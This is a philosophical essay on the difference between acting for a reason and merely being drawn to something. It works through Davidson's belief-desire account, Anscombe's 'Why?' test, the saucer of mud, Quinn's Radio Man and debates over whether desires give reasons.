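# Acting for a Reason and Merely Being Drawn to Something

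## What it means to act for a reason

In the philosophy of action, a person acts for a reason when some consideration guides what she does. For example, she might leave early because the trains are unreliable, or water the tomatoes because the soil is dry. Much activity is not guided in this way. A fire is active when it burns a log, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* points out, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes human intentional action from all of these as an exercise of reason. Philosophers disagree about what makes it different, even in the case of the smallest movements.

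Suppose a woman crosses a room and picks up a blue jar, and a friend asks what she wants with it. In the first version, she just finds herself going for the jar and has no answer. In the second, she tells him that the jar is blue. In the third, she tells him that it holds the flour for tonight's bread.

Suppose a woman gets up from her chair and goes to a blue jar. Asked why, she might say that she had no particular reason, that the jar is blue, or that she wants the flour in it to make bread. Her movements would look the same in each case. The second answer identifies something about the jar that mattered to her, and she would presumably have stayed in her chair if it had been green. But this answer explains little, since many things are blue and she has not said what she wants with a blue one. The third answer connects the jar to the flour and the flour to the bread, and if she is told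 that the flour is in the tin, she will go to the tin instead. Her behaviour is now much easier to understand, but that does not settle whether it is a different kind of behaviour. She may act for a reason even in the first case, one too slight to mention, or she may do so only when she wants to make bread.

### Causes, motivating reasons and normative reasons

A friend who asks "Why did you pick that up?" may be asking for different things. A cause of her behaviour is anything that helped to bring it about, such as sunlight on the glaze, a missed lunch, or a childhood in which such jars held sweets. These may be at work in every version without her knowing. A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which she acts, such as that the jar holds the flour. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, whether or not anybody notices it.

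The same consideration can be both a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason, which moves someone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016, revised 2024) gives the example of a Chancellor who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may both count in favour of it and motivate her. A corrupt Chancellor could impose the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but her motivating reason would not be a normative reason for a Chancellor to impose it. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, used the example of a man who jumps into a canal because of a false belief to show that a person can have either kind of reason without the other. The man has a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason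 not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know of it.

The baker could be in a similar position. If her flatmate moved the flour this morning and filled the jar with plaster, nothing about the jar's contents favours her picking it up. Some philosophers would then deny that the proposition that the jar holds the flour is her reason, and would call it an apparent reason. Others allow a false proposition to be a motivating reason as long as the agent believes it. The second usage is more useful here because a baker who is wrong about the flour acts for a reason just as fully as one who is right.

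An action can also be explained by something that is neither a normative nor a motivating reason. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief and his jealousy both explain the killing, but when he deliberates he thinks about what he believes she has done, and hardly at all about his own state of mind. The distinction also holds when the agent's belief is true. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of John, who punches Peter on finding out that Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason, and his knowledge of it explains the punch. Similarly, in the first version of the jar case, the fact that the jar drew the woman may well explain why she moved, but it does not yet give us a motivating reason.

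### One action, several descriptions

Any action can be described in more ways than the person doing it has in mind. The American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers on the subject are collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), imagined a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's desire to turn on the light gives his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, even though the two are the same event. A reason therefore explains an action only under certain descriptions, because if it explained the event however it was described, the man's reason for flipping the switch would also be his reason for alerting the prowler.

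Keshav Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, gives the example of a gardener who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer. He sprays the lawn intentionally, and his reason is that doing so will kill the weeds. But he does not spray grass killer intentionally, and it would be very odd to say that he sprayed grass killer because it would kill the weeds.

Davidson used the same idea to separate what people do from what merely happens to them. On his criterion, a person is the agent of an event if what she does is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman spills her coffee. She may do it on purpose, she may tip out the cup believing it holds tea, or someone else may jog her hand. The spilling is her action in the first two cases but not in the third. In the second case she does not intentionally spill the coffee, but she does intentionally empty the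 cup, and here emptying the cup is spilling the coffee. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, though there is only one killing.

When the woman picks up the jar, she may also frighten a moth and uncover a ring of dust on the shelf, but she has no reason for doing either. In the first version, she may well pick up the jar intentionally, under that description, and have nothing to add about why.

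### Davidson's belief-desire account

Around 1960 many philosophers under Wittgenstein's influence held that a reason makes sense of an action by fitting it into a pattern, and that this has nothing to do with causing it. Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He began from the thought that nobody can explain an action simply by reporting that it appealed to the agent; the explanation has to indicate what about it appealed. He then described what he called a primary reason. An agent performs an action A, under a description d, for a primary reason only if two conditions hold:

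1. The agent has a pro-attitude towards actions with some property F, and believes that A, under d, has F.
2. This pair of attitudes causes A.

A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude. Davidson includes desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions, as well as lifelong traits and passing fancies. For the baker, F is something like "gets me the flour for the bread". For the woman who likes the colour, it is "gets me something blue". In the first version, the only candidate for F seems to be "gets me that jar".

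Davidson added the causal condition because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on action, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes Gus can give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes Gus sells it. Each desire, with its matching belief, gives him a reason to go, but he goes for the haircut. According to Davidson, this is because only the desire for a haircut and its matching belief caused him to go.

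Opponents of the causal view have had to find another way to tell the pairs apart. One proposal relies on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it without the taste, but not without the health benefit, then health was her reason. Defenders of the proposal hold that such facts depend on the goal-directed structure of the action, not on mental causes. The test seems good, but it leaves open what makes the facts about Mary true, and the causal theorist can readily answer that mental causes do.

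A. I. Melden, one of Davidson's targets, had objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to signal is connected in meaning to signalling. Davidson replied that people often describe events in terms of their causes. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still two separate things.

A different worry concerns the first condition taken alone. Prades (2007), in *Acting without reasons*, attacked a later definition by Michael Smith, on which a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it is a motivating reason. Prades imagined a decent philosopher, Roger Good, who longs for his neighbour's old copy of Hume's *Treatise* and knows that poisoning the neighbour would be an easy way to get it. He has no desire to poison anyone, but on Smith's definition he has a motivating reason to do it, and nearly everybody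 has motivating reasons to do countless dreadful things. Prades concludes, convincingly, that when philosophers talk of motivating reasons, they have in mind someone actually being moved.

Most philosophers have also given up the idea that the reason is the pair of mental states. Jonathan Dancy argued that it must be possible to act for a good reason, that good reasons are facts, and that a state of mind is not a fact. The baker's reason is what she believes, that the jar holds the flour, rather than her believing it. Davidson's account can largely accommodate this correction, because the attitudes may still have to help cause the action whenever someone acts for a reason, even if the reason itself is what the agent believes.

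It is less clear how much a pro-attitude has to contain. Davidson held that whenever someone acts for a reason there was, from the agent's point of view, something to be said for the action. Yet he also counted as a pro-attitude a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, which the man may never think worth satisfying, even at the moment he gives in. These two remarks are in tension. If a yen is enough, the woman in the first version acts for a reason, because she has an urge to pick up the jar and knows that she is picking it up. Davidson at least partly accepted this. He suggested that a person who answers "For no reason" may mean only that she had no reason besides wanting to do it. By contrast, Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) helped to found the field, allowed on Singh's reading that people do some things intentionally and for no reason at all.

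### The climber

Davidson described the best-known difficulty for his own account in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They therefore cause his hand to open, as Davidson's account requires, but he does not choose to let go or do it intentionally. Bill Brewer says that the attitudes provide a reason for letting go, but they are not why the climber does it.

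Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the right attitudes cause the right movement in the wrong way. The problem remains even if we require the belief and the want to first produce a further want to loosen his hold, since that want could unnerve him just as badly.

Davidson also discussed a case he took from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman acts and gets the death he wanted, yet it seems wrong to call the killing intentional. Requiring events to roughly follow the agent's plan would exclude this case. The climber's case is harder because the problem arises between his attitudes and the movement of his own hand.

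Philosophers have proposed several conditions on how attitudes must cause a movement for it to be done for a reason. Alfred Mele requires the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone letting go on purpose would open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky, while someone whose hand slipped from nerves would not adjust in this way. Harry Frankfurt appealed to guidance, holding that a movement is an action because it is controlled while it is under way, not because of something that precedes it. None of these proposals has won general agreement. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to give the agent's reason for it, and he later withdrew the hope, voiced in 1963, of stating sufficient conditions. Anscombe thought that no causal connection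 would ever turn out to be the right one. The climber example alone does not establish her view, since it shows only that fitting attitudes and causation are insufficient together. Both could still be necessary, and anyone who drops causation still has to explain why Larry's trip was for the haircut.

Guidance seems the most promising of the repairs, since it is what the climber's hand lacks. But it is much less help in telling the three women apart. The woman in the first version also opens her fingers to the width of the jar and steps round the chair in her way. A cat stalking a bird controls its movements at least as finely. Control over a movement may therefore be part of acting for a reason without being what distinguishes it from attraction. Attraction here means being drawn or disposed to go for something, whether or not one feels anything or has a view of what is worth having in it.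 When attraction guides what an agent does, is that enough for the agent to be acting for a reason? If not, what must be added?

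## Anscombe's question "Why?" as a test of intelligibility

Acting for a reason might require, in addition to attraction, an answer to the question "Why?". In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) proposed that an action is intentional if this question applies to it in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting.

People also ask "Why?" when they want a cause or evidence. In an example from Speaks's *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (2004), someone says that the cafeteria is serving french fries and gives as his evidence that he saw the sign.

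It would be circular to explain the special sense of "Why?" in terms of reasons for acting and then explain reasons for acting in terms of that question. Anscombe therefore began with the replies a person gives to refuse the question, which show that it does not apply to what that person did.

### Refusing the question

A person can refuse the question by saying that she did not know she was doing the thing. The gardener in Singh's example would say this if asked why he was spraying grass killer, though he could readily explain why he was spraying the lawn.

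This may demand too much self-knowledge. Someone who tries to make ten carbon copies at once may not know whether he is succeeding until he checks, but if he succeeds, he has made ten copies intentionally. Speaks considers a weaker requirement, that there must be something the agent does in the belief that he is doing it. The person making copies would meet it if he believes he is pressing hard on the paper as he does so. But we can't use the weaker requirement to determine under which descriptions an action is intentional, which was the purpose of the test.

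A person can also reply that the movement was involuntary. Anscombe could not take this word for granted, since it needs explaining about as much as "intentional" does. She started instead from things that people know about themselves without observation. A woman usually knows that her knee is bent without looking at it or relying on a tingle in it. She may know in the same way that her body jerked as she was falling asleep. But she does not know in this way what made it jerk, so she has no answer to "Why?".

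Finally, a person refuses the question if her answer gives only evidence or a cause. A student who says he is going to fail an exam because he has failed all the others is making a prediction and giving his evidence. If he says instead that he is going to fail because he wants to annoy his parents, he is expressing an intention. A man who says he knocked a cup off the table because something startled him is giving a cause. He may know what made him jump without having to work it out, but he did not jump in order to achieve anything.

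Some reasons look like causes of this kind. A man who says that he killed someone because the victim had killed his brother also cites a past event. Anscombe held that his answer gives a reason because it involves ideas of good and harm. He thinks of the earlier killing as a harm, and of his own act as harm done in return. She accepted that the line between reasons and causes is not always sharp. "I put it down because he told me to" could give either one.

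How well Anscombe's test works depends on how well we can already tell reasons from causes. Speaks points out that a dizzy man can know without observation both that he is falling and that dizziness is making him fall, though he does not fall intentionally. So this kind of self-knowledge is not enough for intentional action. Anscombe can still exclude the fall because dizziness is only a cause, but she then has to rely heavily on the ideas of good and harm to distinguish reasons from causes.

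### Acting for no particular reason

A woman who is doodling may answer "Why?" with "No particular reason." Anscombe thought the question still applied, just as the question of how much money I have in my pocket applies even if the answer is "None." On Singh's reading, then, acting intentionally is necessary but not sufficient for acting for a reason.

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, argues that Anscombe's comparison with asking how much money is in someone's pocket fails. Someone can ask "How much?" without assuming that there is any money, because zero is a possible answer. But someone who asks why a woman is drumming her fingers assumes that she has a reason. If she says "No reason", she is correcting him, just as someone accused of stealing tarts corrects the question "Why did you steal them?" by saying that she did not. O'Brien considers the reply that "Why?" applies whenever it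 draws out the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing. She answers that this knowledge would then mark the action as intentional, and the question would be unnecessary.

This is a good objection to using "Why?" to define intentional action. It does not show that acting intentionally requires acting for a reason, because O'Brien also thinks that the woman drums her fingers intentionally and for no reason. Anscombe further argued that there would be no intentional action if people only ever answered "Why?" with "For no particular reason". Even if she was right, it would not follow that every intentional action has a reason.

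Anscombe did not think that people can intelligibly answer "for no particular reason" about any action. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, quotes her example of someone who hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he says that he did it for no particular reason, we will suspect a joke. Anscombe explained that we cannot understand the man, even though his words break no rule of language. Picking up a jar is much more like doodling, so the woman who has no answer need not puzzle anyone. She would be puzzling if she had crossed the city for the jar and still could not say why.

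### The man at the pump

When someone does have reasons, her answers tend to form a series. Anscombe's main example is a man pumping poisoned water into a house. Four things are true of him:

1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is working the pump.
3. He is replenishing the water supply of the house.
4. He is poisoning the people who live there.

If we ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is working the pump. If we ask why he is doing that, he can say he is replenishing the water supply, and so on. Each answer gives his intention in doing what we asked about, and the last gives his intention in all of it. As with Davidson's man at the light switch, this is one action under several descriptions. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the descriptions to nested Russian dolls and says that here "the why is the what", because when the man tells us why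 he is doing one thing, he tells us what else he is doing.

The wider description need not mention anything that happens later. In another of Anscombe's examples, a person puts ink on paper, and in doing so signs her name, joins a petition and keeps a promise. She has done all of these things by the time she lifts the pen.

The agent has to see how the narrower action could bring about the wider one. A man who knows that his camera is in the basement cannot be going upstairs to get it. If he agrees that going upstairs will not get him the camera but keeps climbing, he must be going up for something else.

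The same condition limits how far the series can go. Anscombe's pumper hopes that killing the people in the house, who run the government, will lead to a much better society. As Millgram reads the example, the pumper has no real idea how the killings would lead to that society, so bringing it about is something he hopes for rather than a further thing he is doing.

If the man knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his job, he has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so his answer is not the kind that marks the poisoning as intentional. Millgram takes Anscombe to reject as absurd the apparent implication that people can choose their intentions after the fact. A murderer cannot change what he was doing by deciding, once accused, that he had only meant to earn his pay.

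### Where the questions stop

The pumper's answers all mention further things he is doing, but a person eventually runs out of these. Millgram imagines standing in a row of people at an amusement park. He is waiting in line to buy a ticket so that he can ride the roller coaster. Asked why he wants to ride it, he says that it is fun. Fun is what he sees in the ride, rather than a further action that riding helps him perform.

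Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what the agent finds desirable in the thing he wants. Until he gives one, we can keep asking what he wants it for. After that, the question is out of place, though if he says the thing is fun, we can still ask what sort of fun he expects. We can also criticise him. One of Anscombe's examples is the thought that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. Given this thought, we can understand what the Nazi finds desirable in the killing, but we can still attack his reasoning.

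Things can be desirable in many ways, so no single characterisation has to appear every time. But according to *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), Anscombe required the feature a person likes in a thing to be a real form of good, though she allowed that he may be wrong about whether the thing has it. A man can want a tonic for his health even if the tonic is useless, because health really is worth having.

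Anscombe illustrated the requirement with a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he replies that he does not want it for anything; he just wants it. They may try to find out what he sees in it. If they find nothing, she thought, they will have to treat him as a babbling loon rather than as someone who has told them what he wants.

The man might still go out and collect some mud. Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, and he would be showing that sign, as a cat does when it stalks a bird. Trying to get something is a sign of wanting only in a creature that has some awareness of the thing, since she held that wanting and perceiving cannot be described independently of each other. But the creature need not have any view of what is worth having in the thing, so the man's collecting could show that he is attracted to mud without showing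 what he sees in it. The sign also does not cover everything that people want. A man may want a wife without having anyone in mind, and then there is nobody for him to go after.

Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, doubts that there is a special class of answers that end the "Why?" questions. Suppose someone becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, and asks for a nut cutlet because it is healthy. We can sensibly ask why he wants healthy food, even though "healthy" sounds like a desirability characterisation, and he will answer that it tastes better. If we reply that he really wanted pleasure all along, we can no longer identify desirability characterisations by the fact that they end the questions.

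Gosling's other example is harder to answer. A man on holiday is looking for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. He has always had breakfast and has never asked himself what is good about it. If pressed, he might say that it keeps him going through the morning, but that thought would be new to him and played no part in his going out to look. He is plainly reasoning about how to get breakfast. So either "breakfast" is itself a desirability characterisation, in which case "lunch" and "tea" will have to be as well, or people can reason their way to an action without having such a characterisation in mind.

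Gosling allows that "It's fun" or "It's thrilling" does stop questions about what attracts someone to a thing. He imagines a chess pupil who keeps moving his knight because he thinks of it as a knight in armour leaping over castles. The thrill explains why the move attracts him, but he has no purpose or strategy in making it. Likewise, I may join a dance because it looks fun, without any reasoning. Gosling accepts that "It looks fun" gives my reason in a sense, but not every such reason is the start of a piece of reasoning.

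The breakfast example counts strongly against the claim that all practical reasoning starts from something the agent has already characterised as desirable. It counts less against the weaker claim that what the agent wants must make sense in some way. Everyone understands wanting breakfast, but the man himself may never have thought about it, so it matters whose understanding the test is about.

### Intelligible to others and intelligible to the agent

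In *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Boswell (2018) discusses a man called Dave who was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming. It struck him that he should kneel in front of it, and he did. The car stopped in time. When the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave said he did not know, and 25 years later he still could not explain it.

Cases like this support the intelligibility constraint. In Boswell's version, if an agent does something for a reason, then doing it is intelligible to her. She must have in mind some consideration that gives the action a point. Many defenders explain the constraint by the guise of the good, the thesis that whoever acts for a reason sees something good in what they do, but one can accept the constraint without that explanation.

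Boswell thinks that Anscombe had a different kind of intelligibility in mind. On his reading, she was asking whether a statement that someone wants a certain thing makes sense to anybody. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a grammatical sentence that fails to say anything, and "He wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything" would fail in a similar way. Boswell is interested in how people relate to their own actions, so he asks whether the agent could see a point in what she was doing at the time.

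An action can be intelligible to other people but not to the agent. Boswell imagines that Dave learns in therapy, years later, that he had been afraid of seeming a failure to his father and that kneeling was a kind of prayer for forgiveness. A therapist could then make sense of what Dave did. Boswell grants that in one sense Dave had unconscious motivating reasons. But Dave had no answer to "Why?" when he knelt, so he did not have a reason of his own in the sense relevant to the constraint.

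Conversely, people may understand why they do something that baffles an outsider. Platts, in *The Object of Desire*, imagines such an outsider among people who gnaw the bones of the dead. Platts warns against dismissing people as babbling loons because their desires do not fit what we already find desirable, since they may have noticed some human need that we have overlooked.

Platts's outsider may even begin to feel drawn to the ritual himself, and see it as somehow desirable, before he can say what is desirable about it. Platts calls this a halfway house, and thinks many people are in it with many of their own desires. If he is right, as he seems to be, we should not require an agent to have a polished answer ready, or the constraint would exclude much ordinary action. Unlike Dave, the outsider dimly sees something in the ritual, and he may later find words for it.

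But the agent needs more than a true description of what the action will achieve. Boswell borrows a case in which someone is spray-painting his left shoe and explains that this will make it slightly heavier than the right one. When asked why he wants that, he looks blank. He isn't doing it for a game or a piece of performance art. He has named a real effect of the painting, but neither he nor anyone else can see the point of it. Thinking that one ought to do something isn't enough either, because Dave thought he ought to kneel.

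### Mud, brought here and placed in my hands

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, offers a simpler explanation of why the man who wants mud is so hard to understand. People usually say what they want by naming an object and leave others to work out what they want with it. Someone who wants a fish in a restaurant wants to eat one, while someone who wants a fish on a riverbank, rod in hand, wants to catch one. Hardly anybody wants saucers of mud, so we cannot work out what the man wants with one. Lenman agrees with Anscombe that "we want to know what the having amounts to", but replies that the man can tell us. If he says that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we can tell that he is weird because we know exactly what he wants.

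Lenman separates two easily confused complaints about a want. The weaker is that we cannot see why anyone would want such a thing, and the stronger is that we cannot tell what the person is supposed to want. If a man wants the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, we may have the weaker complaint, but we understand what he wants. Lenman thinks Anscombe meant the stronger one, because she wrote of "babbling" and of depriving the word "want" of its sense. Once we have the full description of the mud, we can tell what is wanted, so the stronger complaint no longer applies.

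Lenman is right about this. We would know how to satisfy the man, and we could predict that he would send back a saucer of sand, so it would be strange to insist that the sentence reporting his want makes no sense.

Anscombe's defenders can reply that her complaint may have been about the man rather than the sentence. When she discussed the answer "For no particular reason", she explained that we fail to understand the man, and they can extend this to the mud case. The extension is reasonable, though hard to reconcile with some of what she wrote about wanting. Platts recommends setting aside cases where it is unclear what someone wants, and considering those where it is clear and we are still puzzled. The man with mud in his hands is such a case, since Lenman describes what would satisfy him but not what he sees in it.

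To show what is missing, Platts compares two versions of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. In Richard Taylor's version, the gods take pity and implant a substance that makes Sisyphus want to roll stones. In Platts's version, Sisyphus rolls the stone because he hopes to appease the gods. He would try other things if he thought they would work better. He might choose a heavier stone to please the gods more, and he would presumably stop if he came to believe they were dead. Taylor's story gives us no reason to expect any of this from the Sisyphus with the implant, who may just go on rolling. Platts concludes that we have no grounds yet for saying that the Sisyphus with the implant has a desire at all. The two do differ in behaviour, but this conclusion seems too strong, since we often speak of wanting where there is only an urge.

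Yao also thinks that an unintelligible desire is more than odd. She ties a desire's intelligibility to whether we can respond to the person with reactive attitudes, such as resentment or gratitude. A brute urge, like the urge of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder to wash her hands seven times before leaving home, gives us little to respond to in this way. Yao thinks an intelligible desire has to be for something that human beings can find attractive, even if it does not seem good. This may include smashing, in a foul mood, something one values.

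Lenman thinks that wants make sense as parts of large and stable patterns, and that an isolated want is not enough for a reason. He doubts that a creature whose only desire was to go on eating plankton would ever form the concept of a reason. He and Anscombe's defenders therefore agree that there is something to explain about the man with the mud. They disagree about whether the explanation must mention something good or need only mention other things he wants.

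His objection also does not refute Boswell's version of the constraint. We can understand what the man wants even though he sees no point in having it. Yet he can answer some questions about what he is doing. He is fetching a saucer to put the mud in, and going to the garden because that is where the mud is. These answers are linked in the same way as the pumper's. Boswell notes a similar difficulty about Radio Man, Warren Quinn's example of someone disposed to turn on radios for no further purpose. Radio Man seems to cross the room for a reason, namely to turn on a radio. If the man who wants the mud has a reason to fetch the saucer, he can act for a reason in pursuit of something he sees no point in having. If he has no such reason, knowing what he is after and how to get it is not enough to give him one.

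## Whether being drawn to something gives a reason

The man who wants a saucer of mud is drawn to it and knows how to get it. Whether he has a reason to fetch it depends partly on whether being drawn to something can by itself give a person a reason to pursue it. Many philosophers seem committed to saying that it can, because they think desires give people reasons, and they explain desire in terms of what people are disposed to do.

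On the simplest theory of this kind, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the usual objection. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in ways that make her stutter, but she does not want to stutter. Most defenders of the theory therefore bring in the agent's beliefs:

A person wants p if and only if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring about p.

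Here p is a state of affairs, such as Janet's having a yellow mango. If Janet wants one, she is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are. She may do none of these things if she is asleep or wants something else more. The woman with the stutter no longer counts as wanting to stutter, since she does not choose her actions based on what will make her stutter.

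The definition still lets in some odd cases. A tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and become so nervous that he serves that way. Some defenders reply that a desire has the function of producing the actions that would satisfy it, while the player's belief does not have the function of producing double faults. Despite such problems, this family of theories is the most widely held. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the idea that desires are essentially motivational states the main dogma about desire, and observe that philosophers rarely defend it in detail.

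The definition does not mention feelings or any view of what is worth having, so someone could meet it while feeling nothing about the thing he pursues.

### Radio Man

Warren Quinn described the case of Radio Man in "Putting Rationality in its Place", an essay in his *Morality and Action* (1993). He imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He would not turn them on to hear music, the news or anything else.

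Radio Man's behaviour need not be a reflex. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, suppose that he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. He is disposed to do what he believes will get the radios around him turned on, so he fits the definition of wanting them on. But he has no positive feeling about turning them on and does not do so as a means to anything else.

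Quinn accepted that this state might help explain causally why he turned on a particular radio. But he wrote that it "does not make the act sensible", and he denied that it gave him even a weak reason to turn the radio on, including when he would lose nothing by doing so.

If Quinn is right, there is something wrong with this argument:

1. To want p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p.
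2. Anyone who wants p has some normative reason to do what will bring about p.
3. Radio Man is disposed to do whatever he believes is likely to get the radios around him turned on.
4. So Radio Man has some normative reason to turn them on.

Philosophers usually call the second premise Humean, after David Hume. Ulrike Heuer has used Radio Man as a counterexample to it. The Space of Reasons (2014), a philosophy blog, points out that her argument works only if Humeans must agree that Radio Man wants to turn on radios. Heuer replies that most of them do, because they define desire by how it leads to action. But a Humean could keep the second premise and give up the first. Quinn did not say which premise was false, because he was not sure whether Radio Man had a desire.

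The argument is about normative reasons, but it also matters for motivating ones. An attraction is someone's motivating reason only if she treats it as counting in favour of what she does, and Quinn's example suggests that a bare attraction does not count in favour of anything.

### A reason too weak to mention

A Humean can also accept the conclusion. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder argues that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote what she wants. If Ronnie wants to dance, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for him to go. Schroeder admits that his view gives people a great many reasons, including some absurd ones. You may have a reason to eat your car, since it contains iron. He thinks we deny having such reasons because we normally mention only reasons strong enough to be worth considering.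 On this view, Radio Man has a reason to turn on radios, but it is so weak that we naturally say he has none.

Smithies and Weiss apply the same idea to Davidson's man who has a yen to drink a can of paint. They think the yen gives him a reason to drink it, but that he has a much stronger reason not to, because the paint will make him sick. If we say that he has no reason to drink it, we convey the truth that he has no reason good enough to act on.

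This works less well for Radio Man. Even a very weak reason should settle what to do when there is no reason against it, and Quinn allowed for radios that Radio Man could turn on without giving anything up. Suppose he is sitting idly next to one of these and leaves it off. On Schroeder's view he seems to make a small mistake, but it is hard to say what he has missed. Schroeder could reply that Radio Man has left a desire unsatisfied. But Quinn was asking whether it matters if this sort of state goes unsatisfied. Schroeder explains well why we might overlook a weak reason, but we would still need grounds for thinking that Radio Man has one.

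### Thin and thick dispositions

Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, think Quinn's example leaves out too much. If all that happens is that Radio Man's arm shoots out and turns the knob whenever he walks past a radio, he no more wants to turn on radios than people want to blink. Normally someone who wants to do something also tends to think about it, plan how to do it and object when others get in the way. If Radio Man has these tendencies too, Copp and Sobel see no difficulty in saying that he wants to turn on radios and does so intentionally.

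Copp and Sobel were replying to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who had used Radio Man to argue that desire, in the ordinary sense, involves seeing something as a reason. They answer that a very young child can want its mother to cuddle it before it has any idea of a reason or of something's being good. They also doubt that adding an evaluative thought to a bare disposition would make it a desire. Radio Man might keep thinking how nice it would be if every radio nearby were on, and still insist that he did not want to turn them on and would like a doctor to get rid of the thought. His disposition and his recurring thought would then be two symptoms of an obsession.

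Even if Radio Man has the thicker dispositions, he might say that he has no desire to turn on radios. Copp and Sobel compare him to an ex-smoker who feels an urge to smoke but says she has no desire for a cigarette. They take her to mean that she does not endorse her desire.

Copp and Sobel are right that people can want things without thinking them good, and that Quinn's example, as he described it, tells us little about desire in general. But they have not shown that the more fully described Radio Man has a reason to turn on radios. If we learn that he also plans his route past electrical shops and complains when they are shut, we can predict more of what he will do, but turning on radios looks no more sensible than before. Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, compares such an urge to the state of a drinks machine that takes in a dollar and puts out a can. That state gives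 no reason for dispensing the can. The child seems different. It has some reason to seek its mother's arms, perhaps because of how it feels about being in or out of them.

### The reflective access constraint

Smithies and Weiss argue that feeling is what Radio Man lacks. They are concerned with subjective reasons, which are facts that help make an action rational given the agent's limited information. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin is about to drink from a glass that he has good grounds for thinking contains gin, but it contains petrol. Drinking it is rational for him, though anyone who knew what was in the glass would advise him not to.

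Smithies and Weiss begin with what they call the reflective access constraint: a person has a reason to do something only if it is rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has one. They then imagine Radio Man reflecting on what he is doing. He does not feel like listening to the radio, he does not enjoy turning radios on, and nobody benefits from it. The only other candidate for a reason is his disposition, and Smithies and Weiss rule this out because he could discover it only by watching what he does. They add that even if he knew about it, being disposed to do something would not count in favour of doing it. So it is not rational for him to believe on reflection that he has a reason, and by the constraint he has none.

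Smithies and Weiss support the constraint with an example from the philosopher of mind Ned Block. Block imagined someone who forms reliable beliefs about objects in a blind part of his visual field, without consciously seeing them. If this person has no evidence that he is reliable, he seems to have no reason to believe that there is an X in front of him, even when he is right. Smithies and Weiss also think the constraint explains why it is irrational to do something while doubting that doing it is rational.

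Smithies and Weiss deny that the constraint demands too much thought of people, because it can be rational for someone to believe something she cannot work out. For example, Watson has the same evidence as Sherlock Holmes that Moriarty is the murderer, though only Holmes can draw the conclusion. The constraint also does not require an endless series of beliefs. If I have a reason to act, I also have a reason to believe that I have one, and so on, but I do not have to form all of these beliefs.

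A Humean can accept the constraint and still resist the argument. The first ground depends on Radio Man having no inside knowledge of his disposition, but if he has Copp and Sobel's thicker dispositions, he could notice himself thinking about radios and planning how to reach them. So the argument depends mainly on the second ground, that being disposed to do something does not count in favour of doing it. Humeans deny this when the disposition is a desire. The constraint specifies what Radio Man would have to be able to discover, but it does not show that what he discovers is not a reason.

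### What felt attraction could add

Now suppose that Radio Man comes to feel attracted to turning on a radio for its own sake. On Smithies and Weiss's account, he can now reason as follows:

1. I feel attracted to the prospect of turning on this radio.
2. If I feel attracted to this prospect, I have a reason to turn on the radio.
3. So I have a reason to turn on the radio.

He knows the first step by introspection, and Smithies and Weiss think he can know the second just by thinking about it. If we replace "feel attracted to" with "am disposed to bring about", the second step no longer looks obvious.

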